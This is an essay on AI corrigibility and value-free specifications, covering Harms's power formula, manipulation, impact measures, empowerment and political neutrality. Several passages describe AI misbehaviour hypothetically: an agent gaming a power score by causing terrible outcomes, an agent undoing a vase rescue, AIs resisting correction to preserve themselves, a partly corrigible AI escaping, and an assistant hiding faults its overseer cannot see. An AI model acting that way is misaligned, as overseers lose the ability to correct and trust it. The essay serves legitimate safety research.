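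The designers also choose the principal, meaning the person or group the AI answers to. Harms complains that present chatbots have no clear principal, since they serve partly the company and partly the user. In his version, a company might be the principal and lend the AI to users. The AI would refuse to help a user make a bioweapon because the company's staff wouldn't want it to, but it would help if the company did want the weapon. Harms acknowledges that such a system is extremely vulnerable to misuse, and says a superintelligent one must answer only to "wise representatives", which means somebody has to decide who is wise. One reviewer of *0. CAST* who admires the plan still worries that it will concentrate power too much.

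At the clinic, the principal could be the nurse or the manager. If the manager wants to put off patients whose complaints are expensive to treat, an assistant that answers to the manager will help, and one that answers to the nurse probably won't. The definition of corrigibility is the same in both cases. Harms doesn't say that the result would be neutral, so this objection applies more to the claim that the specification contains no values than to his plan.

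Other designs for corrigible agents include a task. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a way to turn nearly any goal into a version that accepts updates. The agent predicts the reward it would get if it could prevent updates without losing any reward, and it pursues that predicted reward one step at a time. This removes its reason to resist correction, but someone still has to supply the goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi) combines five utility functions, which its title calls values: deference, keeping the off switch available, truthfulness, low impact and a limited reward for the task. They are strictly ranked, so no gain on a lower function can make up for a loss on a higher one. Ranking truthfulness against low impact is a value judgement.

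### A formula for a person's power

Harms also tried to write corrigibility as mathematics. His formula multiplies how much the AI increases a person's power by how little it changes her values. To measure power, he compares two cases and judges both by the values she really has:

power = value of the outcome when she acts on her own values − value when she acts on values drawn at random

His example is Queen Alice, who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite food 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. If her servants always bring what she orders, her dinner is worth 0.9 × 80 + 0.05 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 70 on average. Someone with randomly drawn tastes would order each food equally often, and those dinners would be worth an average of (80 + 10 − 50)/3, or about 13.3, to Alice. Her power is the difference, about 56.7. If the servants bring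 the wrong food 30% of the time, her power falls to about 31.

Harms wanted Alice's power to come from her orders, so in both cases the formula takes everything else about her, such as her body language, from the randomly drawn values. If the servants ignore her orders and read her body language instead, the two cases are the same and her power is 0, even though in real life she would get pizza every night. Harms accepts this result because a queen whose orders make no difference has no power.

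To draw values at random, the formula requires a distribution over possible values, which Harms calls *Q*. In the example, *Q* gives every food a score between −100 and 100, with all whole numbers equally likely. Suppose instead that half the people in *Q* loved pizza best, and the other half were divided equally between cake and broccoli. Even with nothing in the palace changed, random orders would then be worth 27.5 to Alice, and her power with perfect servants would fall from 56.7 to 42.5.

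Harms can't avoid this by using the values people are likely to have, because an AI could then increase their measured power by making their values more random. He therefore fixes *Q* in advance and gives simpler values more weight, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. What counts as simple depends on the programming language. The formula also uses *Q* when it averages over everyone the AI might have to serve, so an AI with limited time would prepare first for the orders of people with simple values.

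The other factor is the similarity between the person's likely values if the AI acts and her likely values if it does nothing. It runs from 1, for no change, down towards 0. An AI that increases the nurse's power by 40 with a similarity of 0.9 scores 36, which beats the 30 it would score for an increase of 60 with a similarity of 0.5. To calculate the similarity, the AI needs a model of what she values now and how that might change. The measure treats all changes alike. Harms points out that it would discourage an AI from discussing the history of philosophy with someone, since she might learn something. It could even lead the AI to brainwash her into forgetting what she had learned.

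In November 2025 he reported a much worse flaw. The formula subtracts the value of what happens when a person's orders match her other values, so an AI can raise its score by making things terrible in exactly that case. Suppose outcomes are rated from −100 to 100, and one outcome is so bad that nearly everyone in *Q* would rate it −100. An AI that always obeys might score 100 − 0 = 100. An AI that obeys only when a person's orders conflict with her other values, and otherwise brings about the terrible outcome, would score 100 − (−100) = 200. Real people's orders usually fit their values, so this AI would nearly always choose the terrible outcome.

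Harms noticed that the obvious repair, dropping the subtracted part, would create a new problem. When an order is unclear, the AI would do whatever suits the typical values in *Q*, so *Q* would supply the values that the person had not. If most of those values favour gathering resources, the AI might gather them until someone explains the order. Harms now recommends keeping the formula only as a cautionary tale, though he still thinks corrigibility is the best target.

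### Whether manipulation can be defined without values

Harms considers manipulation the hard part of corrigibility. Armstrong (2018) had already argued in *The limits of corrigibility* that a strong version of corrigibility can't specify what counts as manipulation without specifying what people value.

He imagines an ageing billionaire who asks his valet for the family albums while deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire won't look through all of them, so the valet could change the will by putting charming photographs of one grandnephew on top. It would be better to show the billionaire a fair sample, and better still to ask him which qualities matter to him and choose photographs that show them.

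The billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also loves flattery and would admit it if gently coaxed. It isn't clear whether a corrigible valet should coax him. Or the billionaire may be going senile and want to decide as he would have in his prime, but misremember what he was like then. In the hardest case, he wants to give the money to charity and asks the valet to teach him what makes a charity good. The valet could emphasise low administrative costs, suffering animals, or people who live nearby. Each lesson would leave him with different values, all consistent with the vague ideas he started with.

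A machine could learn from examples to avoid threats, lies and emotional abuse. But if it could talk anyone into anything through pleasant conversation, no list of forbidden methods would rule out manipulation. Armstrong concludes that designers have to judge manipulation by its results, comparing the beliefs and values a person ends up with to those she should have ended up with. Making this comparison requires nearly all the work of finding out her true values, and a machine that had done that work could simply serve those values. He allows that the machine may need only a range of acceptable results, and he thinks weaker forms of corrigibility are useful along the way.

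Christiano replied that designers can look at what the AI is trying to do. He would ask it, "What are you trying to achieve in this conversation?" If it answered that it wanted him to believe something, he would tell it to stop, and a corrigible AI would stop. If it lied, further questions would reveal inconsistencies unless it made up an elaborate set of lies. He thinks there are few unclear cases between an AI that answers honestly and one that lies this elaborately, so a definition could use that difference.

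Armstrong was not satisfied, because truthful answers can mislead. A scheming valet could truthfully say that he was helping the billionaire write his will as best he could. Another commenter described an AI that is completely honest but gives too much weight to certain kinds of moral argument. It offers to explain the case for and against some value, does so very clearly, and persuades the user of something wrong. She finds no problem, however many questions she asks. Christiano accepted that this could happen. He wants an AI that changes people's values only in the ways they want, and he doesn't expect it to prevent every moral error.

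His version needs less value content than Armstrong supposed, because we can often recognise a web of lies without knowing which charity is best. But "in the ways they want" also points to the user, and it gives no guidance when she has never thought about how she wants her values to change. The AI's habits of explanation, which come from its training, would then influence the result.

Harms concedes that his formula requires the machine to have a rough understanding of human values, so that it can avoid disturbing them, but he argues that designers don't have to write that understanding down in advance. He would rather train the AI on carefully chosen examples than rely on a formula. A critic worried that the examples might mix several ideas of manipulation, leaving it to chance which one the AI learned. Harms answered that he would start with uncontroversial examples from a few familiar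 tasks, and train the AI to be passive everywhere else. He expects an early version to misunderstand a good deal, but to err on the side of caution.

Harms gives the example of a man who, on Monday, wants his Tuesday self to want to exercise but doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons. Harms thinks a corrigible AI should follow the man's instructions rather than act on the wish behind them, even if his mistrust is unjustified. The AI then has to tell an instruction from a wish, and Harms asks what it should do about a request the man wrote only in his diary. The answer depends on the reading rule, which the definition of corrigibility doesn't include.

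Harms has proposed a test of whether people share a single idea of corrigibility. Researchers would give strangers a short description, ask them how a corrigible agent would behave in various situations, and see whether their answers agree. *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024), a sympathetic review, gives some reason to doubt that they would. It describes corrigibility as less complex than democracy or human values, but notes that people who try to describe it come up with a variety of concepts, many of which seem unworkable. Agreement would be encouraging for training, but it wouldn't prove that the idea is free of values, since people might agree because they share the relevant ones.

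### Measuring impact without values

An impact measure is a penalty for changing the world too much. If it works, a machine with a badly chosen goal can do only limited harm. Turner once listed properties that such a measure should have, including that it should be value-agnostic, meaning that nobody needs to know what people want in order to apply it. His reason was that designers want an impact measure in case the machine fails to learn human values, and a measure built on those learned values would fail at the same time.

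Turner's own measure, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action by how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals, which don't have to be goals that anyone has. Suppose the clinic's assistant can speed up its work by deleting old messages. This earns it 6 points but changes its ability to achieve two of the other goals, by 5 and by 3. The penalty is 8, so deleting scores 6 − 8 = −2 and the assistant keeps the messages. If the designers halve the penalty's weight, deleting scores 6 − 4 = 2 and it deletes them. The measure doesn't refer to values, but somebody has to choose the weight, and that requires a view about how much disruption the clinic's work is worth.

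Rohin Shah raised a more basic objection. If people had cared enormously about remaining the best players of the game Go, then AlphaGo, the program that beat the leading human players, would have been a catastrophe. A measure that ignores values can't distinguish that world from ours, so it must either allow AlphaGo in both or forbid it in both. Shah concluded that any notion of impact will depend on values, fail to prevent some catastrophes, or stop the AI from doing anything useful. He added that a penalty so large that the agent always does nothing would meet nearly all of Turner's requirements.

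Turner answered that a low-impact agent could beat us at Go and we could still win again, for instance by switching it off. Real catastrophes destroy our ability to achieve many different goals, whereas we can recover from a lost game. One defeat could be catastrophic for someone who cared enough about never losing, but Turner said that our goals are "simply not of this form".

This is a reasonable belief about people, but it is a belief about what they value. The measure itself may contain no values, yet Turner's argument that it is safe depends on human goals being mostly recoverable. In the same discussion, a critic suggested a goal that may not be recoverable, that of never causing an instance of extreme suffering. Turner doubted that people have that goal in such an absolute form, so by then the two were arguing about human values.

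Turner later added a notice to his list saying he no longer endorsed this way of grading impact measures. In the account that replaced it, an event has a big impact on someone if it changes how well she can get what she wants. This definition makes impact depend on the person, although the penalty in his algorithm can still use goals that nobody has.

Armstrong takes a middle position, using the example of a robot that can take a shorter route if it kicks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody can get exactly the same water back, so the change is irreversible. This usually doesn't matter, but it could matter a great deal if the bucket held something valuable, and physics alone doesn't show which case the robot is in. One writer replied that designers can give more weight to some changes than others, and can infer many of those weights from how people have already arranged the world.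 The writer agreed that impact measures may use some information about values, as long as they need less of it than a machine that has to learn all of those values.

Armstrong thinks low impact and corrigibility require some human preferences, but not all of them, because people with very different values can agree about what counts as a small change. A rough count supports him. Suppose the assistant can affect 100 kinds of things at the clinic. Marking each one as important or unimportant takes at most 100 bits. Ranking all 100 by importance takes log₂(100!) bits, or about 525, and saying how much each one matters takes more. The strict nurse and the tolerant nurse might also give nearly identical marks, since they disagree mostly about tone.

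Some side effects don't fit even this scheme. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues described an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it breaks. After collecting the reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. To prevent this, the designers have to tell the agent that saving the vase was the goal, and that undoing the rescue doesn't count as removing a side effect.

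### Giving people more options

Another way to avoid specifying values is to have a machine increase what people can do and let them decide how to use those abilities. Jacob Cannell defended a version of this in his 2022 essay *Empowerment is (almost) all we need*. In this literature, empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between a person's actions and what happens to her afterwards. If all her options work reliably, her empowerment is log₂ of the number of different outcomes she can bring about.

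Suppose the dizzy patient could continue her tablets, lower the dose, switch to another drug or stop under supervision. If the assistant explains how to arrange each of these with her doctor, she has four options, or 2 bits. If it sends her a catalogue of 32 pillboxes in different colours, she has 32 options, or 5 bits, so an assistant that maximised empowerment measured this way would send the catalogue.

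A defender can reply that this covers only one day. Over ten years, a patient who has a stroke loses far more options than any catalogue could give her, so a machine that planned for the long term would take care of her blood pressure. This is a good reply, and it explains much of the idea's appeal. Health, money, knowledge and freedom all increase what a person can do, whatever she wants to do.

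But people also want things that reduce their options. A dying patient may ask for enough morphine to be comfortable, even though it will make her too drowsy to do much else. Someone who marries, has a child or promises to look after a parent deliberately gives up many possible futures. To treat these choices correctly, a machine has to take into account that some outcomes matter more to people than the number of options they have.

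The designers also have to decide whose options to count. If patients can message the clinic at any hour, they have more options and the nurse has fewer. A total for the whole clinic would count an added option for her the same as one for a patient, and a lawyer who wanted to limit the clinic's liability might suggest a different total.

### Neutral procedures

Political philosophers have long argued about whether a state can be neutral between citizens who disagree about how to live, and their distinctions are useful here. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls distinguished neutral procedures, aims and effects. A procedure is neutral if people can justify it without appealing to any moral values, or by appealing only to values such as impartiality. An institution has a neutral aim if nobody designed it to favour one way of life. Its effects are neutral if no way of life gains or loses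 followers because of it, which Rawls thought impossible for any real society. He didn't claim that his own theory was procedurally neutral, because its principles of justice have moral content.

The clinic's managers may have a neutral aim, with no opinion about blunt drafts and only a wish for a nurse to check what goes out. The effects still won't be neutral. If the strict nurse and the tolerant nurse both judge all 1,024 kinds of draft described earlier, they disagree about 112, all of them blunt.

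| Rule for combining the two verdicts | What happens to the 112 kinds of draft |
|---|---|
| Send if either nurse approves | All of them go out |
| Send only if both approve | None of them goes out |
| Toss a coin when they disagree | About half go out |

All three rules treat the nurses alike in that swapping their names changes nothing. But the tolerant nurse always gets her way under the rule that needs one approval, and the strict nurse always gets hers under the rule that needs two. The coin favors neither nurse, but it leaves the tone of replies to patients to chance.

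A mathematical proof can establish what neutrality requires, but not that neutrality is desirable. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, simple majority voting is the only rule that always gives a result, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets any single voter break a tie. When two nurses disagree, the result is a tie. If the clinic settles ties by not sending the draft, it no longer treats the options alike. This is probably reasonable, since a wrong reply can do more harm than a late one, but it depends on a judgement about harm. May's theorem also takes the list of voters as given, and a clinic that let patients vote would get different results from the same neutral rule.

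In a related argument from 2020, Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, said that the technical part of AI alignment can't be neatly separated from the choice of values, because a technical method may suit some moral theories better than others. He was responding to researchers who hoped to solve the technical part first and let society choose the values later. Reinforcement learning usually looks for the behaviour with the largest total reward, which fits a utilitarian's views better than those of someone who believes in rights that no total can override. If the clinic's assistant maximises the sum of the nurse's scores, it will let one reply drop from 10 to 0 so that eleven others can each gain a point. An engineer might choose a sum because it is easy to compute, without noticing that it allows a much worse reply to one patient for the sake of slightly better replies to eleven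 others.

Gabriel suggested that designers pursue fairness by looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept, perhaps each group for its own reasons. A clinic could defend its two-nurse rule to patients and staff in this way, promising them that the rule is fair, which is better than promising that it is value-free.

### Less to get wrong

The best argument for these proposals is that, even if they aren't value-free, they contain fewer values than a full account of what people want, and a shorter specification has fewer places for a mistake. Suppose each bit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A specification of 100 bits then has a 99% chance of having no errors, while one of 100,000 bits has a chance of about 1 in 22,000.

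This calculation makes short specifications look somewhat better than they are, because many errors in a long one are harmless, while a short one may depend on every bit. For example, Harms's one-line formula for power rewarded ruining the universe because of its minus sign.

A better version of the argument is that people can correct the mistakes later. If designers try to give a powerful machine human values and get them slightly wrong, it will protect those values from being changed, whereas a machine that is imperfectly corrigible may still help them find the error. Christiano and Harms both compare this to a valley, where a ball that lands anywhere on the slope rolls towards the bottom. In the clinic, if the assistant has the wrong idea of reassurance but tells the nurse what it is doing and changes when she objects, the wrong idea lasts for a few days.

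*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* gives a related reason for hope. Altered pictures that wouldn't fool a human can fool image classifiers, yet the classifiers are reliable enough for many practical uses. A machine with strange motives might likewise behave well enough. The essay still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives to make a smarter-than-human AI turn down chances to take power.

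Yudkowsky thinks corrigibility may have a simple core, much shorter to describe than human values, but still be harder to train into a machine. Almost any goal gives a machine reasons to preserve itself and gather resources, and corrigibility conflicts with all of them. He compares the task to getting a system that is good at arithmetic to treat 51 as prime. Harms replies that driving in circles is just as useless for most goals, yet designers could train a car to do it. The example shows that an unusual goal can be easy to teach. But the car isn't clever enough to notice what it gives up by driving in circles, so the example doesn't show that such a goal would survive in a machine that is.

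Harms doesn't know how strongly a partly corrigible AI would be drawn towards full corrigibility. He imagines an AI that is 99% corrigible and 1% devoted to making paperclips. It could help its designers remove the 1%, or escape and make paperclips, and he admits that nobody can say which it would choose. In Doom Debates' *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher, agrees that corrigibility is a very good target but objects to the plan of reaching it by finding and patching an AI's faults one at a time.

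Harms has since accepted much of this criticism. He compares the process to repairing an engine that makes a grinding noise. A mechanic replaces parts until the noise stops, then drives the car to check that the fault is gone. Designers can't safely do the same with a very powerful AI, because a failed test might be catastrophic. Without a much better theory of how such minds work, he expects designers to run out of visible faults long before the AI is really corrigible. The nurse at the clinic might correct the assistant every day for three months and then find nothing left to correct, either because the assistant has improved or only because it has stopped making the kinds of mistake she can see.
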